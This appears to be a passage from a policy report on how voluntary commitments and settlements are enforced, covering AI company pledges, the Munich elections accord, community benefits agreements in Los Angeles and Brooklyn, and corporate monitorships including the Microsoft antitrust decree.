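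The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House asked for.

They make three recommendations. Commitments should be precise, stating both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They should target particular companies or kinds of company, because it makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly develops models to protect model weights. And they should let the public verify compliance, for example through a report six months after signing on what each company had done and whether it would have done so without the commitment. The third would do the most to resolve the ambiguity of a zero, because a company that had promised to publish its evidence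 would break that promise by staying silent.

### The Munich accord on elections

Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The number of signatories later reached 27. They made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI-generated election content, such as developing tools to detect it, labelling it and being open with the public about their policies. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

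A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the signatories had reported on three occasions.

| Request for information | Companies that responded |
|---|---|
| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% |
| Progress update on the accord's website, September 2024 | Less than half |
| Brennan Center's own request, December 2024 | 12 of 27 (44%) |

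The decline is weak evidence that companies answer less readily once attention moves on. The last request did come after the American election, but Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and companies would probably take more care over his letter than over an advocacy group's at any time.

Companies that did respond covered about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't say what they did. Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* opened with its role in founding two bodies that set standards for labelling content, both older than the accord. Wording this loose lets a company count work it had already done as progress.

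The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its appendix that the reviewers accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. The reviewers still rated many commitments as only partly met because the companies' reports were too vague to support a higher rating. The companies had not agreed on measures of progress, so they reported different things and outsiders couldn't compare them. The Brennan Center recommended that future accords specify what companies must report and that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits.

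### The case for loose wording

Vague commitments are easier to sign. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that the Munich accord's vagueness and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies. A chip designer, a social network and a maker of voice-cloning software could hardly have met the same numerical target. An accord that includes most of an industry also gives senators and reporters a reason to question companies that would otherwise have promised nothing, as Warner did in his letter.

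Loose wording also leaves companies room to experiment. Wang and colleagues criticise voluntary measures but accept that they let companies try different approaches, work across countries with different laws, and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. A company that faces a penalty for missing a number may focus on the number itself, and Meta's housing ads are a mild example of this.

Technological change can also make a precise promise obsolete. The White House text of July 2023 used GPT-4 as a reference point for unusually powerful models, but many cheap models have since surpassed it, so that wording would now cover a large share of new releases. A promise to use a particular watermark could similarly tie a company to a method that people had learned to defeat.

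These are good reasons not to fix every detail on the day of signing, when companies and officials may be in a hurry and nobody knows what is achievable, but weaker reasons for never fixing the details. The Meta settlement dealt with the same uncertainty by setting a deadline for agreeing on the numbers, requiring monthly test results until then, and cancelling the whole deal if the talks failed. It raised the targets in stages as the system improved. It also allowed Meta to use other methods of estimating race, as long as the system still worked, and let the two sides ask the judge to change the terms.

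A voluntary commitment could include some of this. The White House companies promised red-teaming by independent experts before major releases, but did not say how much. They could have promised to publish a minimum within six months, such as 20 working days of access for an outside team before each release, and to review it every year. Outsiders could then have checked whether the team got its 20 days. A company could still have met the minimum with a small team or an unfinished version of the model, so the promise would also have needed to specify who would do the testing and which version of the model they would test.

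## Who has the right to enforce the promise

Even a precise promise needs someone who can go to court to enforce it. Usually only signatories can, so the choice of who signs can determine whether an agreement is enforced years later. In Los Angeles in 2001, a coalition of unions and residents wrote its own right to sue into the agreement, while in Brooklyn in 2005 the developer chose who would sign.

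### The Los Angeles agreement

In May 2000 the owners of the Staples Center, a sports arena in downtown Los Angeles, announced plans to surround it with hotels, shops, offices and apartments. The site lay among some of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Twenty-nine organisations, including two unions, joined about 300 residents to bargain with the developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG). *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?* (Marantz, 2015) uses public records and 30 interviews to examine what became of the deal.

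The coalition drew leverage from its unions' political influence and from the threat of a lawsuit under the California Environmental Quality Act, which lets private groups challenge a government's study of a project's environmental effects. A lawsuit might have delayed or stopped the project. The threat had limits, though, because the hotel workers' union expected many permanent jobs from the project and the union's president was wary of delay. Some residents wanted to rethink the whole plan but did not get their way.

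The coalition wanted its own right to enforce the promise because it did not trust the city to do so. Los Angeles had passed a living-wage law in 1997, and an evaluation a year later called the city's implementation of it "remarkably passive". A 2004 audit found that the city's redevelopment agency often failed to check whether poorer tenants were living in the homes built for them.

AEG and the coalition therefore signed a second contract, the Cooperation Agreement, alongside the CBA. It let coalition members ask a court to enforce the CBA without waiting for the city. In return, they promised to testify in favour of the project and gave up certain legal claims, including some environmental ones. By Salkin and Lavine's reasoning, the waiver was sounder than the promise to testify. The CBA also bound anyone who later bought or leased land in the district from AEG. Three months later, the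 city wrote the CBA into its own development agreement, so officials could enforce it too.

### What the coalition could sue over

Marantz examined 16 of the agreement's main provisions. He classed ten as enforceable, two as unenforceable and four as ambiguous. The promises that mattered most to residents were mostly in the last two groups.

| Promise | Enforceable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
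| 70% of jobs to pay a living wage | No | Reported as met in 2013, unknown before |
| Half of available jobs to go to targeted applicants, such as poor local residents | No | Unknown |
| Yearly report on wages | Yes | No report until 2014 |
| Yearly report on targeted hiring | Ambiguous | No report found |
| Affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes in the district | Ambiguous | Met, mostly by subsidising other builders |
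| Priority for family homes when building off-site | Ambiguous | 200 of 377 homes were dormitory units |
| $1 million for parks and recreation | Yes | Paid |
| Parks projects finished within five years | Ambiguous | One on time, one almost six years late |

The right to sue did little to enforce the promise on jobs. If fewer than 56% of jobs paid a living wage for two consecutive years, and AEG had also broken certain other obligations, it had to meet the coalition to discuss further steps. Nobody could tell whether those conditions had been met, because AEG filed no wage reports for more than a decade. It filed its first on the day Marantz emailed AEG's lawyer to ask for one.

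That report listed 3,430 living-wage jobs out of 4,667, or 73%. The total included 613 Staples Center jobs that the CBA had excluded from the count. AEG explained that these employees also worked elsewhere in the district. Without them, the share drops to 69.6%, just under the goal. Any job under a union contract counted as living-wage, regardless of its pay, and the city's living-wage law probably covered many of the employers anyway. In the restaurants and cafés, only about a fifth of jobs met the standard.

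Marantz never obtained the reports on targeted hiring, despite repeated requests to the non-profit that was supposed to write them. Neither AEG nor the city clerk had any record of them. It is unclear whether the coalition could have sued for them, since the body responsible for the reports was not a party to the Cooperation Agreement. Saito and Truong (2014) had concluded in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* that AEG met its hiring goals, but Marantz objected that they gave no project-wide figures for any six-month period, the CBA's measure of success.

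The CBA required AEG to "develop or cause to be developed" one affordable home for every five homes in the district, but it did not define that phrase. The pressure to build came at first from the city, which refused permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until developers had finished 40 affordable ones. In 2005, after AEG had sold some of the land, the city revised its agreement and capped the developers' contribution at $40,000 per affordable home, with no adjustment for inflation. The coalition protested that this would not pay for a home, but the loose wording of the CBA left it little basis for a lawsuit. Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million, around a tenth of what the subsidised homes cost. Public programmes and banks paid for most of the rest.

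The coalition's contract did help it once, by giving it more bargaining power than critics without a contract would have had. The revised agreement gave one of the new landowners credit for helping to build 200 dormitory units for young people in job training, and a coalition lawyer objected that the community benefits agreement gave priority to family housing. The coalition agreed not to press the objection after AEG and the landowner's parent company each gave $200,000 to a community land trust.

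It is hard to say how much the agreement added to what the law already required. Metropolitan Lofts, a nearby apartment building with no CBA, reserved 20% of its homes for households earning no more than half the area's median income, while the CBA required only 6% at that level. But Metropolitan Lofts had no apartments with three or four bedrooms, and the projects AEG supported had 84. AEG could also ask the city to deduct its parks money from fees it would have owed anyway, and the coalition had promised to back the request. A coalition lawyer told Marantz that members would rather direct the money themselves than have it disappear into a city account as fees.

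Marantz found no evidence that the coalition ever sued to enforce the living-wage law, although the CBA allowed it to. AEG did pay the sums that the CBA stated clearly. The possibility of a lawsuit may have encouraged AEG to pay, but the city could also enforce the CBA and controlled AEG's permits, so AEG might have paid even if the coalition had no right to sue.

### Who signed at Atlantic Yards

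In 2003 the developer Forest City Ratner announced Atlantic Yards, a plan to build a basketball arena and thousands of apartments on and around a Brooklyn rail yard. Of the apartments, 2,250 were to be affordable. Eight community groups signed a community benefits agreement (CBA) in 2005. According to City Limits, a New York news site, the developer had picked the groups and funded some of them. One funded group, BUILD, was to oversee job training and had started with the developer's money. Forest City was open about the arrangement. One of its executives said in 2005 that "we will have to partially fund many of these programs", according to WNYC's *As Barclays Opens, Neighbors Still Grumble*.

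The CBA required the signatories' executive committee to hire an independent compliance monitor "as soon as reasonably practicable", with the developer paying up to $100,000 a year. Atlantic Yards Report (2006), a blog by the journalist Norman Oder, noted that the developer had not yet funded the post. Nobody ever filled the post, which was still vacant in 2012 according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Still No Compliance Monitor At Brooklyn’s Atlantic Yards* (2012), although the contract treated the monitor as its main means of enforcement. The signatories could have sued over this, but Atlantic Yards Report (2011) found that none had tried.

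A group that depends on a developer's money has little reason to sue the developer, and several of these groups soon closed, which left them unable to sue. ACORN, which had negotiated the housing terms, closed in 2010, and BUILD closed in 2012. By about 2022, most of the eight groups were defunct or dormant. Forest City had by then sold the arena and most of its stake in the housing, and the CBA, unlike the one in Los Angeles, had no clause binding later owners. Ten trainees who never received the apprenticeships they expected did sue Forest City and BUILD, and settled for more than $300,000.

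Other New York agreements had similar weaknesses. Only politicians signed the agreement for the new Yankee Stadium, and all of them had left office by the time City Limits looked into it. For a shopping mall in the Bronx, the developer, the Related Companies, chose four signatories close to the city government, among them Hostos, a public college. "Hostos is not going to sue the Related Companies," said a lawyer who had worked with groups that refused to sign.

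Public enforcement can work better where officials have the records and the will to enforce. In Detroit, contractors building a hockey arena paid more than $5 million in fines because only 25% of their workforce was local, instead of the required 50%. A consultant on such agreements told City Limits that city agencies make the best overseers because they can see payrolls, though he thought organised neighbours mattered most. *Community Benefits Agreements* (2026), which includes case studies of the Los Angeles and Brooklyn deals, advises coalitions to run themselves like non-profit organisations and to write funding into the agreement. These steps might have kept more of the Brooklyn signatories operating, though not made them independent.

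### The deadline of May 2025

A second group, BrooklynSpeaks, obtained a much stronger promise in 2014. It had threatened to sue over the delays, arguing that they violated fair-housing law. Empire State Development (ESD), the state agency in charge of the project, settled by agreeing to a May 2025 deadline for all 2,250 affordable apartments. The developer would owe damages of $2,000 a month for each one missing, and the money would pay for affordable housing nearby. At the time of the settlement, a Chinese-owned company, Greenland USA, was taking over most of the housing.

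When the deadline passed, 876 apartments were missing, so Greenland seemed to owe about $1.75 million a month. It had already defaulted on $286 million in loans. Greenland blamed state agencies for delaying approvals and threatened to sue if the state tried to collect the damages, and the state decided not to collect them, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property news site. BrooklynSpeaks and local politicians replied that the 2014 settlement barred ESD from suspending the damages "unilaterally" and said they might sue (Gothamist, *Brooklyn leaders say NY can't suspend millions in affordable housing penalties*, 2025). ESD maintained that it had not waived anything and could still collect.

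In October 2025, ESD approved a new development team, the investment firm Cirrus and the builder LCOR, and accepted $12 million from it in place of the damages. A spokeswoman told Atlantic Yards Report (2025) that the figure was negotiated and did not correspond to any particular period. At the agreed rate, $12 million covers less than seven months of damages. Under the original formula, the damages would have reached about $31.5 million by the end of November 2026. BrooklynSpeaks' *In the new Atlantic Yards plan, the public pays more* estimates that they would eventually have reached nearly $180 million, given how long the missing apartments are likely to take.

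There is a reasonable case for what ESD did. Greenland was in financial trouble and could argue that the delay was not its fault. Even Oder, one of the agency's most persistent critics, answered "maybe" in Atlantic Yards Report's *Does developer Greenland USA have a case for Unavoidable Delay?* (2025). A long lawsuit might also have frightened off the only team willing to take over. ESD kept the right to claim the damages back to June 2025, less what the new team had already paid, if the team did not sign a memorandum setting out its plans by 31 July 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Cirrus, LCOR Taking Over Pacific Park* (2025). But ESD could put off using this right by extending the deadline "in its sole discretion", according to the agency's letter to Cirrus, which Oder obtained through a freedom of information request and reported in *Waiting for the MOU*.

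The plan that ESD and the developers presented in June 2026 changed the original bargain as well.

| | Approved plan | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All apartments | 6,430 | 8,812 |
| Affordable apartments | 2,250 | about 2,615 |
| Affordable share | 35% | 30% |
| Public subsidy for platforms over the rail yard | None | $700 million |

The state had committed only $175 million of the subsidy by that summer, and BrooklynSpeaks expects the last affordable apartments to arrive in 2040 or later. Oder's *At Atlantic Yards Town Hall, Talk of Progress* reports that an ESD official said at a public meeting in July that the project documents would contain "many measures for accountability", which the agency and the developers still had to work out. By September, the state had begun the approval process for the plan with the governor's support, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot,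 New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026).

This outcome came about despite sustained attention. Oder has followed Atlantic Yards for about two decades, local politicians demanded the money, and anyone could count the missing apartments. The 2014 promise was also precise, with a deadline and set damages. But ESD controlled collection, and it preferred finished buildings to damages. BrooklynSpeaks wanted the damages but would first have had to persuade a court that ESD could not waive them.

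Private groups can also choose to settle. In 2022 the developer of two sites on nearby Atlantic Avenue promised to make 35% of the apartments affordable. After interest rates rose, the non-profit partners that a local council member had recruited agreed to renegotiate, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026). The share in the two buildings is now 25%, but the developer gave up a third lot for 46 affordable homes, which brings the share across all three sites back to 35%. Engquist's *Bait and switch?* (2026) defends the result on the grounds that the original deal no longer made financial sense. The partners at least got something in return, as the Los Angeles coalition had with its land trust.

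### Agreements with technology companies

In some prominent deals with technology companies, a government holds the right to enforce the promises, and residents only advise or watch. In 2011, San Francisco offered a payroll-tax break to keep Twitter in the city and attract other employers to mid-Market, a run-down stretch of its main street. Companies with payrolls above $1 million had to sign a CBA with the city administrator to get it. Twitter, Zendesk and several others signed, with promises that included grants, volunteering and purchases from local businesses. A citizens' committee advised on the terms, but its members were not parties to the contracts. The city could withhold the tax break if a company broke its promises, but it lost that leverage when the tax break expired in 2019.

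Google's Downtown West project in San Jose shows how a company can leave a commitment unfulfilled without breaching it. In 2021 the city approved Google's plan for offices, shops and 4,000 homes on about 80 acres. The development agreement included a community benefits package worth about $200 million, but much of the money would fall due only as Google built the offices. Google paused the project in 2023, before building any of the offices. A city can't sue for a payment that is not yet due, even if the contract is clear and its lawyers are willing to enforce it.

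The 2014 Brooklyn settlement put more of this risk on the developer, because damages started on a calendar date whether or not anyone was building. A company will resist such a term, since it may have to pay for community benefits while the project earns it nothing. The company may also have run out of money by that date, as Greenland nearly had. A payment at signing avoids both problems, although a community that takes all its money up front has less leverage over the remaining promises.

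Data centres have led to a new round of these agreements. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre that the developer Related Digital planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled the following month through a consent judgment, which works like a consent decree. Its public terms included about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, as well as limits on noise and a cooling system designed to save water.

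The township can therefore go back to the judge if the developer breaks the terms. Neighbours who hear the fans at night did not sign the settlement, so they would normally have to persuade the township to act. The township is small and has already settled once rather than fight this developer in court.

### Promises made to nobody in particular

A pledge has no other signatory to enforce it, but others can sometimes do so under deception law. The FTC can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Many states also let consumers sue under their laws, which the federal law does not.

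The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and a software trade association launched the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014, when parents were worried about what educational technology companies did with children's data. Several hundred companies signed, promising, among other things, not to sell students' personal information and to keep it secure. The organisers stressed that signing was a public statement that the Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce.

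Enforcement has been rare, and the FTC seems never to have brought a case that rested mainly on the pledge. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the FTC that Google had broken the pledge by collecting the browsing records of students who used its Chromebook laptops. Google denied it, and the FTC took no public action. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate Education from the list of signatories after a breach that exposed the data of millions of students. Three states reached a $5.1 million settlement with the company in November 2025, and the FTC announced its own case the next month, almost four years after the breach. The FTC's case concerned poor security and what Illuminate had told schools about protecting data.

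This is partly because the FTC polices much of the American economy with limited staff and can pursue only a fraction of the complaints it receives. The law is also easier to apply to a promise about what a company is doing now, such as "We do not sell student data," because an investigator can find out whether it is true. A promise like "We will spend $1 billion on housing" states an intention, which may have been honest at the time even if the company later changes its mind. Few people will have bought anything because of it, either. Facebook's housing pledge would be hard to challenge for both reasons.

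## Monitors and technical committees inside the company

The Los Angeles coalition had the right to sue AEG, but for more than a decade it had no wage reports with which to check whether it had grounds to. Prosecutors and courts sometimes avoid this problem by placing an outside monitor inside the company. In the model above, the monitor raises p, the chance that someone finds a breach and acts on it, at least until the appointment ends.

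Long before prosecutors used outside monitors, American courts appointed them to oversee prisons and to clean up labour unions that organised crime had controlled. For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009), Ford and Hess interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants, and many of the monitors traced their role to those unions. The union trustees had mixed results. They learned little from each other because they published no reports and rarely met.

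### From appointment to exit

Prosecutors tend to choose monitors they know and trust. Of 40 monitors on a list the Justice Department gave Congress in 2008, 30 had worked for the government and 23 had been prosecutors. Companies may also want a former prosecutor, because the government is more likely to believe a good report from one. Compliance consultants told Ford and Hess that these lawyers know what the law forbids but often have little experience getting employees to follow it.

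The monitor then writes a work plan listing the people to interview and the documents to review. Under the agreement with Baker Hughes, an oil services company, both the company and the Justice Department could comment on the plan before work began. Other monitors planned as they went along. The plan matters because the agreements are often vague about how thoroughly a monitor should investigate. Two monitors with nearly identical duties understood them quite differently. One dealt with the company's culture almost every day, while the other found the word hard to define.

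All the monitors read the company's policies and interviewed staff, but some spoke only to senior managers, who tend to view their company more favorably than other employees do. Others sat in on meetings or visited branch offices before managers could prepare anyone. Inexperience can also lead a monitor to misread what they find. One lawyer who later became a monitor took a rarely used whistleblowing hotline as a sign of a healthy company. Compliance consultants disagreed, since employees who fear retaliation or expect nothing to change may stay silent.

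Monitors report in writing to the prosecutors and the company, typically three times over two or three years. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb's 2005 agreement was stricter. Its monitor reported every quarter, prosecutors saw each report before the company's managers did, and the chief executive had to meet the prosecutors to discuss it.

Monitors make recommendations in their reports. Some can only advise, while the monitor at BMS could order any step he thought necessary for the company to comply with the agreement. Some interviewees preferred persuasion to orders because they believed that reforms last only if the company works them out for itself. A monitor can also help employees who already want reform. One compliance officer got their own proposals into the monitor's report, which made it hard for management to refuse them.

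Prosecutors can usually extend a monitorship, but most end on schedule, and a few end early. Hardly anyone checks on the company afterwards. Civil regulators can pass a monitor's reports to their own examiners, who use them to plan later inspections, but prosecutors have no such staff.

The BMS case shows that a monitor's favorable final report guarantees little. The monitor discovered wrongdoing unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job. In his last report, the monitor praised the company's "outstanding global compliance program". The agreement expired in June 2007. That September, BMS agreed to pay more than $515 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, some of which had taken place while the monitor was there.

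### Violations before, during and after

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) tested whether monitors reduce lawbreaking more generally, using 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted each company's violations using a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies for offences ranging from wage violations to bribery.

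They then compared how violations changed in the two groups of companies:

effect = (M during − M before) − (U during − U before)

where M is the average for monitored companies and U the average for unmonitored ones, both on a logarithmic scale so that the result can be read as a percentage. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new law or a recession.

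Violations at monitored companies were 18% to 25% lower while the monitor was on site, depending on which other terms of the agreement the researchers took into account. The researchers found no significant difference after the monitor left.

Gallo and colleagues translate this into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems too high because they apply the percentages to the average company's 46 violations over all 20 years of data. At that rate, a company would commit about six violations during an average monitorship of 31 months, so the monitor would prevent one or two.

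Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. Companies with monitors had paid larger penalties and had fewer independent directors, and companies that reported their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched companies with and without monitors in three ways. First, they compared companies within the same broad categories of size, penalty, board independence and similar features. Second, they gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones, until the two groups had similar averages. Third, they used software to find agreements that required similar reforms in similar words, after removing the passages about the monitor.

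The table gives the change in violations at monitored companies relative to unmonitored ones, converted into percentages from the study's basic estimates.

| Comparison | Between the misconduct and the agreement | While the monitor was on site | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | −6% | −23% | −9% |
| Same broad categories | −17% | −25% | −13% |
| Weighted to similar averages | +1% | −27% | −2% |
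| Similarly worded agreements | −4% | −18% | −2% |

All four reductions during the monitorship are statistically significant, though the one for similarly worded agreements is significant only at the 10% level. None of the differences after the monitor left is significant, but that does not prove the effect disappeared. Without matching, the 95% confidence interval for the later period runs from about 26% fewer violations to 12% more, so the data are compatible with both a complete relapse and no relapse at all. In two of the three matched comparisons, the estimated lasting effect is close to zero, which makes a real relapse more likely.

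### Could selection explain the result?

The method compares each company with its own past, so a fixed difference between the groups, such as a worse culture at the monitored companies, can't explain this pattern. A hidden factor could explain it only if it changed when the monitor arrived and changed back when the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues calculate that such factors would need to be at least twice as important as everything they measured to account for the whole effect. Politics also made the assignment of monitors somewhat arbitrary. The Justice Department used them widely under President Obama, cut back in 2018 and changed course again in 2021, so similar companies could be treated differently depending on when they settled.

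The threat of prosecution is one factor that could follow this pattern. A monitor typically leaves around the time the agreement expires, and the threat ends with the agreement. Unmonitored companies face the threat too, but it may be stronger for those with the worst cases, which are also the ones that get monitors. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the threat.

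Some companies may also have begun to reform before the monitor arrived. In a comparison of companies in the same broad categories, violations at the monitored ones had already fallen by 17% before the agreement, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The other comparisons show little sign of an early fall.

Surprisingly, violations also fell in areas unrelated to the original case. Nearly half the monitors were appointed in foreign bribery cases, but 62% of the violations in the data concerned employment or the environment. Leaving out violations of the kind that had led to the agreement barely changed the results. A monitor may make a whole company more careful, or something else during these years, such as a retreat from risky business, may have reduced violations of every kind.

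Selection probably explains some of the 18% to 25% effect. It is a weaker explanation for why violations rose again, so there is better evidence that the effect was temporary than there is for its size.

Violations may also have fallen because agencies trusted the monitor to keep the company in line, inspected it less and so found fewer violations. Gallo and colleagues tested this using inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found no significant drop. But among companies that the EPA had inspected at least once, inspections were roughly 23% lower during the monitorship. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance, but it is about as large as the fall in violations. Inspections stayed about 20% lower after the monitor left, even as violations rose again, which is evidence against this explanation. The test covers only one agency.

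### Did the companies change, or only behave?

If monitors had changed how companies thought about the law, the improvement should have lasted. Gallo and colleagues looked for such a change in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors and analysts. They analyzed only the questions and answers, because executives read the rest from a script. They used software to find words that tend to appear in the same contexts as "ethics" and "compliance", then measured how often those words came up, giving more weight to the more distinctive ones.

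By this measure, executives at monitored companies talked about compliance 24% to 28% more while the monitor was on site, relative to executives at other companies. The estimated increase was just as large after the monitor left, but it was less precise and so no longer statistically significant. This gives little support to Gallo and colleagues' conclusion that these norms returned to their earlier level.

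Another problem with the measure is that analysts are likely to ask about compliance when a company has a monitor, so executives may talk about it more without caring about it more. The researchers also tested whether the change in norms caused the fall in violations. The effect they report is only weakly significant, and its sign is positive, which would ordinarily mean that stronger norms went with more violations.

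Monitors who had done the job before, or who stayed longer, seemed to leave more lasting changes. Executives at their companies were still talking more about compliance after the monitor left. Experience could plausibly help, since Ford and Hess found that monitors learned by trial and error at the company's expense. But only about 14 of the monitors had served before, and the results are significant only at the 10% level. At companies with longer monitorships, talk of compliance had already increased before the monitor arrived. Neither experience nor length of service had a significant effect on violations.

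Monitors are expensive, so managers have a reason to want them gone. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including the monitor's staff, or about 2% of a company's yearly net income. One reportedly cost $130 million. After the monitor left, companies applied for about 43% fewer patents than comparable companies, and the value of their patents, judged by stock market reactions, was 56% lower. (The study's text gives the first figure as 43 patents, but the estimate is a proportion.) Both results are only weakly significant. Research spending had fallen during the monitorship, which may explain the later drop in patents, but the companies' larger fines and more serious scandals might also have made them cautious.

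### Software experts at Microsoft

The closest precedent for inspecting a technology company is the antitrust decree that bound Microsoft from 2002 to 2011. American courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly. An appeals court threw out an order to break up the company, and Microsoft then settled with the federal government and nine states. Other states sought a tougher remedy but got nearly the same terms.

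Among other things, Microsoft had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers. Other companies could then build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did, but only if they had complete and accurate documentation of the protocols.

A lawyer would have struggled to judge such documents, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design and programming. The governments chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve unless both sides agreed. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on the company's campus. The members could interview Microsoft's employees and read its source code.

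Licensing was supposed to start in August 2002, but the documents were incomplete and hard to use. A status report filed in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2006) described two projects by the committee to find what was missing. The committee could find errors but could not make Microsoft's engineers fix them quickly. In a joint report of May 2006, the governments said that Microsoft had been unable to turn the committee's work into better documents in time. Microsoft had offered to let licensees read the source code of its server software at no extra charge. This serious concession was no substitute for proper documents, and the two sides agreed that Microsoft would rewrite them.

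In a joint motion of August 2006, they also agreed to extend the licensing provisions from November 2007 to November 2009, and the committee's term to match. The governments could ask for three more years after that, and Microsoft promised not to object. In 2007 the committee hired a consulting firm to check how Microsoft had decided which protocols it had to include, according to that year's status report. Microsoft had delivered the last set of rewritten documents by the time of a 2008 report, and the committee kept finding problems for it to correct.

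The other provisions of the states' judgments were still due to expire in November 2007. Ten states and the District of Columbia asked Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly to extend them to 2012, and the federal government opposed the request. Her *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2008) extended them to November 2009 because of "extreme and unforeseen delay" with the documents. She had meant the provisions to work together, which they could not do while one was barely working. She added that the extension was not a punishment. Nobody had asked her to find Microsoft in breach, because the two sides had negotiated a solution to every problem.

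In 2009 the parties agreed to extend the decree by another 18 months. It expired in May 2011, after eight and a half years instead of five. Digital Trends noted in *Federal antitrust oversight of Microsoft formally ends* that the company no longer had to show the federal government that it was complying.

Three experts with access to everything made it hard for Microsoft to pass off poor documents as good ones, though they did not get the documents finished on time. Regular reports kept the problem in front of the judge, who had power over the company. The Justice Department's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation [Browser and Middleware] Settlement Information* lists 30 joint reports on compliance between July 2003 and April 2011, or about one every three months. The extensions also removed the usual reward for delay, because if the decree had expired in 2007, Microsoft would have escaped a duty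 it had never properly carried out.

This commitment seems to have outlived its enforcement. Microsoft (2006) said that it would keep documenting and licensing the protocols voluntarily after the provisions expired, and that the work would become a normal part of developing its products. It has continued to publish such documents since the decree ended. In the model's terms, the rewriting had lowered c, because updating a good set of documents costs less than creating one. But Microsoft was also under pressure from the European Commission, which had ordered similar disclosures in 2004 and fined it heavily for being late.

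In 2008 Kollar-Kotelly wrote that she could not know what effect the documents would have on competition in the market, which by then had gone more than five years without them.

### Apple's quarrel with its monitor

Microsoft mostly cooperated with its committee, but a company can fight its monitor. In July 2013 a federal judge, Denise Cote, ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. Papers filed the next month, while she was considering remedies, included a copy of the Microsoft judgment. Cote ordered Apple to accept a monitor for two years and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. Apple had not negotiated this arrangement and was appealing the ruling.

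Apple and Bromwich were in open conflict within weeks. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, and his first bill was about $138,000 for two weeks' work. He asked early on to interview Apple's top executives and directors. Apple accused him of conducting a roving investigation to increase his fees, and he complained that the company was blocking his access. Apple asked Cote to remove him, and she refused. In February 2014 an appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he would check Apple's antitrust policies and training and not search for new violations.

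The Justice Department recommended in October 2015 ending the monitorship on schedule. It said Apple had put a meaningful compliance programme in place, although the company had never developed a cooperative relationship with Bromwich. The monitorship therefore achieved its narrow purpose, but lawyers spent much of the first few months arguing over questions the order could have settled in advance, such as the monitor's rates and whom he could interview.

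### Who gets to read the reports

Bromwich's reports went into the public court record, but most monitors' reports never become public, and those that do are often heavily redacted. Courts and prosecutors want to protect trade secrets, and most of the monitors who spoke to Ford and Hess thought secrecy helped them learn the truth. Employees are more willing to talk if their words won't appear in a newspaper. One monitor said people at the company had been "hungry to talk" to him.

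Secrecy also makes a monitor's work hard to judge. Investors can't tell whether a company has reformed, and other companies can't learn what prosecutors consider a good compliance programme. New monitors can't read about what earlier ones tried. One person Ford and Hess interviewed said of the agreements that "there's nobody out there evaluating these things", so people may learn of a failure only if the company is caught again. In a summary of research by Gallo and colleagues, Chicago Booth reports that Tomy called for more transparency about monitors.

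Publishing a summary may not be enough. BMS's monitor published one, and a reader in the summer of 2007 would have concluded that the company had reformed. The summary contained the monitor's praise but little that an outsider could have used to check it.

Under the Microsoft decree, by contrast, the source code and the company's internal documents stayed confidential, but the reports to the judge were public. Microsoft and the governments wrote separate sections of these reports, and neither side had to endorse the other's. Readers could therefore compare the two accounts of Microsoft's progress each quarter.

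The decree generally barred the committee from testifying in court, presumably so that Microsoft would be more open with its members. If the governments had accused Microsoft of a breach, they would have had to prove it without their best-informed witnesses. The parties recognised this problem in 2007 and agreed that the committee could testify about its check on the list of protocols, if the judge approved.

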